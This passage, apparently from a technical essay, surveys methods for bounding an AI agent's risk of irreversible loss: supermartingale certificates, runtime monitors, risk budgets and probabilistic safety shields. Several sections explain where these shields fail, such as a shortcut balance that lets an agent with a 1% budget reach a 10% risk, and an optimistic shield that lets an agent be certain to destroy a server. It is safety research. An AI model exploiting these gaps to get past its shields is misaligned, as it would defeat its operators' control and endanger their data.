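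In more complicated systems, it is often hard to find a function that satisfies the condition everywhere. Tkachev and Abate use a version that only needs to hold near the absorbing set. In one of their examples, the state is a point in a plane, the safe set is a square reaching 0.6 from the centre in each direction, and the disturbances fade as the point approaches the centre. The squared distance from the centre falls on average whenever the point is within 0.5 of it, but not near every corner of the square. If the point starts 0.1 from the centre, the chance that it ever leaves the square is at most 0.1²/0.5², or 4%. Calculating the chance for every starting point took 24 hours of computing, with an error of up to 0.23.

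(A risk budget can act as a supermartingale too, if the amount spent is at least the risk taken.)

### Certificates for learned controllers

Engineers now apply the method to controllers that are neural networks, using another neural network as g. This g must satisfy the condition in every state, but it is trained on only some of them. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, divide the state space into small cells and use a limit on how quickly the functions can change within each cell. If the condition holds at a cell's test point by a large enough margin, it holds throughout the cell.

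The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of variables. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), this is why methods for systems that move in discrete steps have mostly handled only a few variables. The paper's own method, for systems that move continuously, trains a controller and its certificate together and enforces the conditions as hard constraints across the whole region. A second version, based on sampled states, scales better, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

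Another approach uses the value function, which reinforcement learning already produces. It estimates how much reward a policy will collect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that a value function can encode a certificate if the rewards are chosen suitably. Suppose a policy is certain to keep returning home, and the expected time to return has a fixed upper limit. If each step at home earns a reward of 1, the value rises on average while the system is on its way home. Subtracting this value from its maximum possible value gives a function that falls on average, which certifies the return.

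This was checked on a small grid world with finitely many states, where the value function can be calculated exactly. The result covers only requirements that the policy satisfies with probability 1, so it can't certify a 98% chance of never being lost. It also doesn't apply to an agent that keeps installing upgrades on the server, because that agent is certain to stop coming home.

All these certificates depend on a model, so a controller may lose its guarantee when it runs outside the simulator. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, propose watching the running system for signs that the certificate no longer holds. In one example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same amount with probability 1/4. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which should fall by 0.005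 per step on average. On a steep slope the robot slips more often, and the distance may stop falling.

A single slip doesn't show that the certificate has failed, so the monitor tests it by placing imaginary bets. It starts with $1, bets that g will rise more than the certificate allows, and raises an alarm if it reaches $20. As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

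Giacobbe and colleagues tested several versions on systems whose behaviour differed from the model. The best version for local problems gives more weight to what happened in similar states:

| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm, out of 50 | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Building with 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Building with 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Controller with 20% weaker input | 50 | 2,264 |
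| Controller with 5% weaker input | 16 | Fewer than half detected |
| Tanks with a burst probability of 0.35 | 0 | None detected |

With the 5% weaker input, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Another test used 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates under changed conditions. The version that accounted for similarity between states raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the versions that ignored it.

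A monitor can therefore detect when a model is wrong about ordinary behaviour, such as when a reserve gains units less often than expected. It can't detect the one-in-a-million leak in time, because a system with the leak behaves exactly like one without it until the event that wipes out the reserve.

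## Over what period should the risk be bounded, and how should it be divided?

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of losing recoverability, eventual loss is certain when the system runs indefinitely, but the risk over a thousand steps is only about one in a thousand. A limit on risk therefore means little until someone chooses the period it covers. They must then decide how much of the permitted risk the system may take at each step.

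### A mission of known length

The simplest case is a mission that lasts exactly N steps. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, compare two ways to limit its risk. A stage-wise constraint limits the chance that the system is outside its safe region at each step, taken separately. A mission-wide constraint limits the chance that it is outside at any point in the mission. For a self-driving car, the mission-wide constraint limits the chance of a collision during the whole drive.

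The union bound connects the two. If the system is safe at each step with probability at least s, the chance that it is ever unsafe is at most N × (1 − s). To make the whole mission safe with probability at least S, it is therefore enough that

s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N.

In other words, each step gets an equal share, (1 − S)/N, of the permitted risk. For a mission that must be safe with probability 99%, this gives:

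| Steps in the mission | Required safety at each step | Permitted risk at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99999 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999999 | 1 in 100 million |

As N grows, the requirement at each step eventually allows almost no risk. Wang and Gros call this very conservative for long missions, because it can rule out plans that would easily meet the mission-wide limit. This happens because the union bound may count one failure many times and, separately, because equal shares may allocate risk to steps that don't need it.

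### Counting each failure once

If a car leaves the road and takes ten steps to get back, the union bound counts that single failure ten times. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) calculate how much of the risk limit this double counting can leave unused. If at most one of the N possible failures can happen in any run, none is unused. If all N failures always happen together, the true risk is 1/N of the limit. If they are independent, the unused amount is roughly the square of the limit, so a 1% limit corresponds to a true risk of just over 0.99%.

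For permanent loss, the waste depends on whether the designer adds up the chances of *being* lost at each step or of *becoming* lost at each step. Suppose an agent in the wait-or-work system works once, with a 0.001 risk of loss, and then waits for 999 steps. Its chance of being lost is 0.001 at each of the 1,000 steps. These chances add up to 1, so the union bound is useless, although the true risk is only 0.001. Its chance of becoming lost is 0.001 at the first step and 0 afterwards, which adds up to exactly the true risk.

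For any mission, the chances of losing recoverability at each step, as judged from the start, add up exactly to the total risk, because the loss can happen only once. A designer should therefore divide the risk limit among these chances. A step's hazard is its chance of loss given that recoverability has lasted until then. Dividing the limit among the hazards instead leaves very little of it unused when the limit is small.

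Correlation can also help when the same uncertainty affects many steps. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies simulated driving in which conditions such as traffic density stay fixed during a drive. The forecast of these conditions is wrong with probability at most α. If the forecast is right, the car breaches its safety margin at each step with probability at most q. If the car always finds an action that passes its safety check, the risk of a breach over a window of n steps is at most α + nq.

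For a longer period of T steps, Tomashevskiy adds up the bounds for successive windows. With illustrative values of α = 0.01, q = 0.0001 and windows of n = 10 steps, this gives 11% for 100 steps. But if all ten windows belong to one drive, the forecast is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, so α can be counted once. The bound is then α + Tq, or 2%. Both bounds grow with T until they no longer limit the risk, the first reaching 100% by 910 steps and the second by 9,900.

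### Spending risk where it helps

Equal shares would be a poor choice even if the union bound were exact. Ono and colleagues illustrate what they call risk allocation with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. A better plan than keeping a constant distance from the wall is to drive close to it at the corner, where this shortens the route, and keep well away from it on the straight, where being close saves no time.

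*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* uses the same rule.

The allowances in this 2026 paper can differ between constraints, as long as they total no more than the overall limit.

Dividing the risk unequally can help a lot in wait-or-work. With a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, equal shares allow a risk of 0.00001 at each step, so the agent may never work. If the designer instead gives 0.001 to each of ten steps and nothing to the others, the agent can work ten times under the same limit.

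Wang and Gros object that finding the best allocation takes a lot of computation and that the result is still conservative. Ono and colleagues reply in effect that most practical problems are close to the best case, because a collision at one time doesn't usually imply collisions at others. If the designer counts each permanent loss only once, the objection about conservatism largely disappears, but finding the best allocation still takes a lot of computation.

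Designers could avoid dividing the risk by giving the planner a large penalty for failure instead of a limit on risk. But in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) point out that the right penalty is hard to choose, because a high one may make the system too cautious and a low one may leave the risk too high. They show that the mission-wide problem can be solved exactly, but only if the controller keeps track of more than the system's current state.

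Some of the allowed risk must also be set aside for replanning. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could take a fresh risk of up to 1 − δ whenever it made a new plan. In the 2021 paper, Wang and Gros avoid this by requiring each new plan to be at least γ times as likely to stay safe from the current state as the rest of the old one, where γ is just below 1. The probability that the whole mission stays safe is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all the γs. If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the mission must be 99% safe after 1,000 replans, each γ can be 0.999995. The controller can always meet this condition by keeping its old plan.

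### When nobody knows the end

If the number of steps is unknown, there is no N to divide by. A designer can instead fix an allowance for every future step in advance, with a finite total of ε. (The total must be finite because a system whose hazards add up to infinity is certain to be lost.) Three common types of schedule are:

| Allowance at step t, for ε = 0.01 | Step 1 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
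|---|---|---|---|
| ε/[t(t + 1)] | 0.005 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 6ε/(π²t²) | 0.0061 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| ε/2ᵗ (geometric) | 0.005 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | About 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³² |

Each schedule adds up to ε over unlimited time. In the top row, 1/[t(t + 1)] equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so all the terms except the first cancel in the sum. The same cancellation shows that after t steps, all future steps together have an allowance of ε/(t + 1). The middle row adds up to ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

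All three schedules give most of their allowance to the first few steps. An agent whose work carries a 0.001 risk per step may work only at steps 1 and 2 under the first two schedules, and only at steps 1, 2 and 3 under the geometric one. If the agent could choose when to use the same total, it could work ten times.

This is a serious problem if the dangerous steps come late. Suppose the server agent has nothing risky to do until step 1,000, when it must move the database to new hardware with a 0.001 risk of loss. Under the top schedule, the allowance for that step is one in 100 million. Even combined, the allowances for that step and all later ones total only 0.00001, because the schedule assigned the other 99.9% of the permitted risk to earlier steps that didn't need it.

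Reducing the allowances more slowly helps only a little. Allowances proportional to 1/[(t + 1) ln²(t + 1)] also have a finite sum. With the same total of 0.01, they allow a risk of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ at step 1,000,000. That is 2,500 times what the top schedule allows at that step, but still only one in 40 billion.

No fixed schedule can solve the problem in general. If the total is 0.01, at most ten steps can have an allowance of 0.001 or more. A designer who knows when the move will happen can give that step a large enough allowance. But if the move is equally likely to fall on any of the first million steps, the chance that the schedule permits it is at most ten in a million.

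Designers can reduce the waste by numbering the risky actions instead of the steps. Wu, Yin and colleagues' self-modifying system can use its limits this way, with one for each proposed change. Under this numbering, the database move would be action 1 whenever it happened, and would get an allowance of 0.005. But the thousandth risky action would still get only one in 100 million. Another option is to let the system carry unused allowance forward, which requires a running record of how much it has used.

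### If operation ends at random

One objection is that no real system runs forever. Companies close, and operators replace old servers and models. If a system stops soon enough, even a constant threshold can limit the total risk.

Suppose that after each step the system survives, operation ends safely with probability s. Let h be the constant hazard and R the total risk of loss before the end. The system is lost at the first step with probability h. Otherwise, with probability (1 − h)(1 − s), it survives and continues, and it then faces the same total risk R again. So

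R = h + (1 − h)(1 − s)R,

which gives

R = h / [h + (1 − h)s].

For a hazard of 0.001, the result depends on s as follows:

| Chance of ending after each step, s | Average length without loss, in steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

The total risk depends on the size of the hazard relative to the chance of ending. If the chance of ending at each step, s, is 0.01, keeping the total risk at 1% requires a hazard of about one in 10,000 per step. This threshold can stay the same at every step instead of shrinking, so a given risk is no harder to permit late in operation than early.

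The argument depends on operators ending the operation. Suppose half of all systems end with probability 0.01 per step, while the other half are so useful that nobody ever turns them off. The total risk is then the average of 9.1% and 100%, or about 55%. A typical system in such a group may have a short life, but we can infer little from that about the systems that stay in use.

Retiring a system must also be safe. If a server holds the only copy of the customer records, turning it off loses them. And if a new agent takes over the same records, the risk to them continues after the old agent is retired.

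### Repair and replacement

Outside help, such as Railway's staff gave PocketOS, lowers the hazard without removing it, so the risk still compounds. If outsiders repair the system with probability r whenever it would otherwise be lost, the effective hazard falls from h to h(1 − r). With h = 0.001 and r = 0.9, it is 0.0001, so the chance of an unrepaired loss reaches 50% after about 6,900 steps instead of 693.

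This calculation treats the outcome of each repair as independent. The 0.9 could instead be the operators' confidence that outsiders can repair every mishap of this kind, with a 0.1 probability that they can repair none. The lifetime risk is then 10%, by the same reasoning as for software that may be free of faults. A record of successful repairs could therefore be more reassuring than the effective hazard implies, if the same method will keep working.

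Replacing the system regularly limits the risk from each system, but the total risk still grows over time. If a company installs a new server every year, and each has a 1% risk of loss during its year, the chance of losing at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

How bad this is depends on what is lost with the server. If the company can restore the data from a copy elsewhere onto a clean machine, it should expect to lose about one server in a hundred years and can carry on afterwards. If each server in turn holds the only copy of the same records, the first loss is permanent, even if the company replaces the hardware every year. The risk limit should therefore apply to whatever cannot be replaced, not to the machine that stores it.

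### Counting copies as well as steps

The same reasoning applies to a fleet of systems running side by side, where a limit on the risk of each whole mission is only a per-step threshold for the fleet. Ono and colleagues imagine a fleet of small automated aircraft whose passengers accept at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or no-fly zone on each flight. If the fleet made 100,000 flights a day, each independently carrying the full permitted risk, there would be a 63% chance each day of at least one such failure.

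AI systems add a complication, because copies of the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a lifetime risk of 1%:

| How the losses are related | At least one copy is lost | All copies are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.996% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| All copies fail together or none does | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of losses is ten in both cases. Independent failures are worse if losing any one copy would be a disaster, but shared failures are far worse if the copies back each other up, so that only losing all of them matters.

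By the union bound, the operators can limit the chance of losing any copy to 1% by giving each of the 1,000 copies a lifetime risk of 0.00001. If they don't know how many copies there will be, they can use a schedule for the copies as well as for the steps. An allowance of

ε / [i(i + 1) × t(t + 1)]

for copy i at its step t adds up to ε over any number of copies and steps. However, it shrinks in two directions at once. With ε = 0.01, the hundredth copy has an allowance of about one in ten billion at its hundredth step.

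A limit per use has the opposite weakness. When the number of users doubles, the expected number of losses doubles too, but the limit stays the same.

### What current proposals specify

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, suggest that society could limit how often accidents of a given size may happen per year. Safety engineers call a set of such limits a societal risk curve. The formal definition of a guaranteed safe system does not specify the numbers. It requires only that the verifier's result lie in "some permissible set", and it also leaves open whether deployment is limited or unlimited.

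The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. Dalrymple (2024) asks for "finite-horizon safety guarantees" in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan. Typically, the guarantee is that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a certain range. If B is "the system is not lost", the guarantee covers the whole period between t₀ and t₁, because loss is permanent. But a new guarantee that begins at t₁ leaves out the risk already survived, just as a renewed forecast does.

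Dalrymple leaves the acceptable level of risk to the people affected, who would also decide whether to go ahead with each new deployment, release or publication. Ammann's May 2026 version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, also leaves acceptable risk levels to deliberation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists the choice of thresholds "for a given application domain" among its open problems. These documents are compatible with a limit per deployment, per year or for all time, although these limits can permit vastly different amounts of risk.

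Capability thresholds are a different kind of limit. The AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023, as described by Dalrymple and colleagues, classify systems by what they can do. A system reaches level 3, for example, if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomous capabilities. The level determines which precautions are appropriate for the system. It doesn't set a maximum probability of harm per use, per year or over a lifetime, so levels can't be added up across releases to give a total risk.

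Both versions of ARIA's plan suggest measuring harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming an agent for records lost in a server room fire, but it doesn't work for permanent loss over unlimited time. If there is a constant risk of fire, the records are certain to be lost eventually even if the agent does nothing. An agent that destroys them tomorrow then adds nothing to the chance that they are *ever* lost. The comparison needs an end date, or it must account for how much sooner the loss happens.

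### Yearly limits or a lifetime limit

The main argument for yearly limits is that conditions far ahead are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests are a weak basis for long-term guarantees because the situations an AI system meets will change, partly as a result of AI itself. A shorter period also makes verification easier, and operators can improve the model before they approve the next period. A strict lifetime limit may be impossible to meet. If fire alone carries a constant risk that nobody can remove, no agent that operates indefinitely can keep its lifetime risk at 1%.

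Yearly risks may also fall as technology improves. If they fall fast enough, the total stays limited even without an explicit lifetime budget. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year:

| Change in the yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 10% a year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves every year | 2% | 2% |

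(Here a fall of 10% means from 1% to 0.9%, then to 0.81%, and so on.)

One argument for a lifetime limit is that a yearly limit doesn't require any such improvement. Operators can add only 1% risk each year, and the total still reaches 63% in a century. A yearly limit is also easy to reset, for example by calling an updated agent a new system. A lifetime limit prevents both problems if it covers everything that puts the same records at risk.

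Experience with ordinary accidents doesn't settle the matter. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A rate per decade makes sense for bridges because people can learn from a collapse and rebuild. They can't apply what they learn if the loss is permanent and affects something that every later system depends on.

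A yearly limit is therefore enough when losses stay contained and people can replace what they lose. Otherwise, the yearly limits should add up to no more than a lifetime total, ε. Operators could still verify the system every year, but in year k they could approve a risk of only ε/[k(k + 1)]. If ε is 1%, this allows 0.5% in the first year, 0.009% in the tenth and 0.0001% in the hundredth. If an unavoidable background risk makes these limits impossible to meet, operators can set a limit for a fixed number of years and state that it doesn't cover the risk after that.

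## How can a running system be held to its remaining risk budget?

A schedule that fixes each step's allowance in advance leaves most of a lifetime risk budget unused, because nobody knows when the dangerous steps will come. A running balance avoids this by starting with the whole budget, say 1%, and having a shield deduct from it as the agent takes risks. Plain subtraction of each risk is slightly too strict, and one natural shortcut can allow a 10% risk under a 1% budget.

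### Splitting the balance among the outcomes

The balance b caps the probability of ever becoming lost from the present state. Each state also has an unavoidable risk, the lowest probability of ever becoming lost that any policy can achieve from there. On the server with one backup, this risk is 0 in *normal*, 0.1 in *fragile* and 1 in *lost*. It is also 0 in *damaged*, because an agent that waits there forever never destroys the backup.

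Before each action, the agent names a new balance for every state that the action might lead to. The shield allows the action if this split meets two conditions:

1. Each possible next state receives at least its unavoidable risk. A lost state therefore receives 1.
2. The average of the new balances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most b.

The system then moves to one of those states and continues with the balance named for it.

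Suppose an agent has a balance of 1% and a single use of "work" carries a 0.4% risk of loss. The lost outcome receives 1. If the agent survives with a balance of x, the second condition requires

0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × x ≤ 0.01,

so x is at most 0.006/0.996, or about 0.602%. This is a little more than the 0.6% that subtraction would leave, because the agent needs the remainder only in the 99.6% of cases where it survives. A second use leaves 0.203%, and the shield then blocks a third. (The agent could still spend the last 0.203% by leaving the third use to chance: it would work with probability 0.51 and then never again.)

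The two conditions limit lifetime risk for the same reason a single forecast at the start does. Averaged over all runs, the balance never rises, so it stays at or below the initial 1%. A lost run has a balance of 1 and no run has a negative balance, so the average is at least the share of runs that are lost, and that share never exceeds 1%. Formally, the balance is a supermartingale that reaches 1 whenever the system is lost.

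### Why the shield has to remember

In the wait-or-work system, where each use of "work" has a risk of 0.001, a surviving agent's balance develops like this:

| Uses survived | Balance | Next use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Allowed |
| 1 | 0.901% | Allowed |
| 5 | 0.504% | Allowed |
| 9 | 0.105% | Allowed |
| 10 | 0.0045% | Blocked |

The agent is at home in every row, so a shield with a fixed threshold would allow the same actions in each. The remaining balance of the risk budget is a single number that gives the shield all the information it needs about the past.

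On the full server, the balance can also go up. Suppose an agent in *normal* has 1% and wants to install an upgrade, restore in stages if the upgrade goes wrong, and salvage if the restore goes wrong. It can arrange to come home with the same balance by every route:

| State after the upgrade | Balance |
|---|---|
| *normal* | 0.999% |
| *damaged* | 1.098% |
| *fragile* | 10.9% |
| *lost* | 100% |

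An agent with a 1% budget can have a balance of 10.9% in *fragile* because only one upgrade in 10,000 leads there, and the agent has accepted a slightly smaller balance in *normal* in advance to allow for it. This method also prevents stuck states. A fixed limit of 0.001 blocks every action in *fragile*, whereas this method always gives each state enough for its safest action.

### Training an agent inside the budget

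*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds this bookkeeping into a new MDP. Each state combines an original state with a balance, and each action combines a choice of original actions with a balance for every next state. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train in the new MDP, where every available action respects the budget.

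The shield first needs an estimate of the unavoidable risk from each state. If an estimate is too low, the agent could reach a state with less risk budget left than even the safest action there would use, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use upper estimates. They require every state to have at least one action for which the average estimate over the next states is no higher than the current state's estimate, so that the agent always has a permitted action.

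The paper proves that any policy that depends only on the current state and balance reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, where p is the starting balance. The proof doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned, so the limit holds from the first training episode. The paper also proves that when the unavoidable risks are known exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model, which tracks the balance, earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit, including policies that use the whole history. With upper estimates of those risks, the reward approaches that optimum as the estimates improve, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below p.

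The experiments used small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with risk limits from 0.1% to 5% per episode. The shielded agent kept to its limit throughout training and earned much more reward than two standard methods for learning under constraints. In the bridge-crossing tasks, it learned far more slowly than an agent without a shield, which could take the direct route near the lava.

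The method requires the probability of every transition that matters for safety, but not the rest of the model, so the model for the Pac-Man shield could leave out the coins and include only the player and the ghost. For an agent on a real server, even a model reduced in this way would be hard to obtain.

### Step budgets and a safe fallback

Choosing a balance for every possible next state also gives the learner many more choices to get right. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement, with a task policy that pursues reward and a fallback policy that tries only to stay safe. At step t, the shield calculates the risk of taking the task policy's action once and following the fallback forever afterwards. If this risk is below a step budget ε_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback chooses one instead.

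By the theorem, if the fallback's own risk from the start is below ε and the step budgets add up to at most ε, the total risk is at most ε, whatever the task policy does. The fallback doesn't have to be the safest possible policy, but a safer one lets the shield approve more actions.

The bound is slightly too low. The proof counts the risk from the task policy's actions but omits the risk from the fallback's actions before the task policy takes over again. Suppose ε is 1%, the first ten steps have budgets of 0.1% each, and every available first action carries a 0.9% risk. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, and the fallback takes an action with the same 0.9% risk. If the system survives, it reaches a home state where waiting is safe, and the task policy can take nine actions with a 0.09% risk each. All the conditions hold, but the total risk is about 1.7%.

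A correct bound is the fallback's starting risk plus the sum of the step budgets, which can come to almost 2ε. Subtracting the fallback's starting risk from ε before dividing the rest among the steps keeps the total within ε. If the system starts at home and waiting there is safe, nothing needs subtracting and the original bound holds.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with the balance-splitting one when both had the exact transition probabilities:

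| Task | Required safety | Step-budget shield: reward, safety | Balance-splitting shield: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

The two safety figures below their targets are within the reported margins of error. The simpler shield earned more in all four tasks, even though the balance-splitting shield allows an optimal policy in theory. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the gap to the number of extra choices the learner faces with the balance-splitting shield.

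### A shortcut that fails when danger comes in stages

Equal step budgets are usually too strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running balance. They deduct only an action's immediate risk, which is the chance that the next state is unsafe, and then adjust the balance for survival. This calculation turned 1% into 0.602%. They deduct only the immediate risk because deducting all future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly.

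This is exact in wait-or-work, because every loss there happens immediately, but it fails on the server. Restoring in stages never leads directly to *lost*, so its immediate risk is 0 and the balance stays at 1%. Its total risk is 0.1%, so it also passes the check on the action. The agent can therefore keep upgrading and restoring until a restore goes wrong and leaves it in *fragile*, which is certain to happen eventually. Even the fallback then has a 10% chance of losing everything, so the agent's lifetime risk is 10% despite its initial budget of 1%.

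The rule that each outcome must receive its unavoidable risk closes this gap. *Fragile* has to receive at least 10%, and a staged restore leads there 1% of the time, so 0.1% is deducted from the balance before each staged restore, whether or not it succeeds.

### Safe shields have to block some safe agents

Ideally, a shield would keep every agent within the lifetime limit (strong safety) and never change the behaviour of an agent that would stay within it anyway (strong permissiveness). Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always do both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both properties.

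In a version of their example, a coin toss gives the agent either job A or job B, and the agent can do each job safely or in a way that destroys the server. The lifetime limit on the risk of losing the server is 50%. An agent that is destructive on either job alone is within the limit, but one that is destructive on both is certain to lose the server.

Suppose the coin has chosen job A and the agent proposes the destructive method. If the shield blocks the method, it interferes with the first agent. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the destructive method on job B to stop the third agent, which interferes with the second. A run on job A gives no evidence of what the agent would have done on job B. With a limit of 0, the conflict disappears because the shield can block every destructive choice without affecting any safe agent.

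Balance splitting avoids the problem by requiring the agent to give the shield more information. Before the toss, the first agent declares a balance of 100% for job A and 0 for job B, and the shield then allows everything it does. The drawback is that the agent has to commit to these balances in advance, which an agent trained without a shield has never learned to do.

For agents that don't declare their plans, Heck and colleagues offer two simple shields. One, the optimistic shield, keeps a running total of incurred risk. Each step adds the increase in unavoidable risk caused by the agent's choice, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. The shield allows risky choices while the total stays within the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions.

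In wait-or-work, the incurred risk after n uses is exactly 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, so the optimistic shield with a 1% limit allows at most ten uses. The shield can fail when runs branch, because it assumes perfect behaviour in every branch that didn't happen. If the agent draws one of a hundred equally likely jobs, a certain disaster on that job counts as an incurred risk of 1/100. The shield allows the disaster whichever job is drawn, so an agent with a 1% limit can be certain to destroy the server.

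The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It adds up incurred safety, the amount by which the agent's choices lower the highest risk that any policy could still run, and allows a risky action only once this total is large enough. This guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but the shield is of little use for indefinite operation. In wait-or-work, the worst policy works forever and is certain to lose recoverability eventually. Waiting doesn't change that, because the agent could always start working later. The incurred safety therefore stays at 0, and the shield never allows "work".

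Heck and colleagues also build shields between these extremes. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then go through a log of past choices and add each one if the riskiest agent that the shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order matters, because an early addition can use up room that a more useful choice needed. For the delivery drone that ignored safety and had a 24% risk without a shield, the results were:

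| Lifetime limit | Risk under the shield | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safest actions only) | 0 | 20.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 65.6% |

The shield used its full limit each time, but a 1% budget gave the drone very little extra freedom. Most of what the drone would otherwise have done was incompatible with a small budget.

### Nested requirements as local promises

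A single balance can enforce P≥0.99(G ¬lost). A nested requirement such as

P≥0.99(G P≥0.95(G ¬lost))

needs more bookkeeping, because it limits both the chance of loss and the chance that the risk of loss ever rises above 5%. Ohlmann and colleagues handle this by attaching a number to each probability operator and a true-or-false mark to each part of the formula. The number is a promise about how likely the operator's condition is to hold from the current state onwards. For formulas like this one, the promises have to satisfy local conditions:

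- The agent may mark P≥q(φ) as true only if the number promised for φ is at least q.
- It may mark "A and B" as true only if it has marked both A and B as true.
- The number for G φ must be 0 if φ isn't marked as true here. Otherwise it can be at most the average of the numbers for G φ in the possible next states.

If these conditions hold in every state the agent can reach, all the promises and the whole formula are true. On the server, no policy has more than a 0.9 chance of avoiding loss from *fragile*, so the inner requirement is false there and the outer number must be 0. In effect, the outer balance counts *fragile* as a loss, while the inner one tracks actual loss.

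Ohlmann and colleagues also give an algorithm for a large class of such formulas. It finds a suitable policy whenever some policy meets all the thresholds with some margin. It works like value iteration but stores a set of achievable combinations of promises for each state instead of a single value. If no suitable policy exists, the algorithm as written never stops.

Their formulas can't include "eventually", and the server example shows why the local conditions wouldn't work for it. An agent that stays in *damaged* could promise at every step to return home with probability 1. It would pass every local check without ever going home, just as 1 satisfied the equation for the recovery value without being the correct value. Promising never to be lost avoids this problem, because a run that postpones its loss forever is never lost.

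A designer who uses this method therefore has to restate recoverability as avoiding lost states. The agent then has to keep a return possible but doesn't have to return, which may be enough if operators can take over. If the agent has to return by itself, a deadline can help. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, on the submarine game Seaquest, the agent had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. They tracked the deadline with a 31-state counter, which made missing it an unsafe state to avoid. A designer could use the same kind of counter to require the server agent to get home within 30 steps, although a late restore would then count against the budget just as a destroyed backup does.

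### Errors in the model and the fallback

The shield deducts the modeled risk of each action, so the balance is only as accurate as the model. If the modeled risk of "work" is 0.0001 per use and the true risk is 0.001, a 1% budget allows 100 uses, which together carry a true risk of 9.5%. As long as the system survives, its balance does not reveal the error.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, work out how far such errors can push an agent over its budget when it has to learn the safety estimates from experience. Their budget limits an expected cost, with later costs counting for less, and their shield relies on a learned estimate of the lowest cost achievable after each action. If this estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

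2Δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which a cost shrinks with each step of delay. With Δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.2. If the only cost is 1 for becoming lost, a budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees very little. The bound gets worse as γ approaches 1, which is the value that counts a distant loss as fully as an immediate one. For lifetime risk, then, a small constant error in the estimate leaves no useful bound. In six simulated robot tasks with discounted costs, the agent mostly stayed under its limit and went over only occasionally, by small amounts.

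*RECREG* has a similar weakness when the agent estimates the transition probabilities from data. The theorem for this case subtracts a fixed 2δ from the confidence at every step, so if δ is one in a million, no confidence is left after 500,000 steps. The agent can avoid part of this loss by using the same estimated model throughout and calculating the risks in it exactly, because a single allowance for a bad model then covers every step.

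An error in modeling the fallback matters most, because the shield uses the fallback whenever it rejects an action. As before, if waiting carries even a tiny constant risk that the model omits, eventual loss of recoverability is certain.

### When the balance starts again

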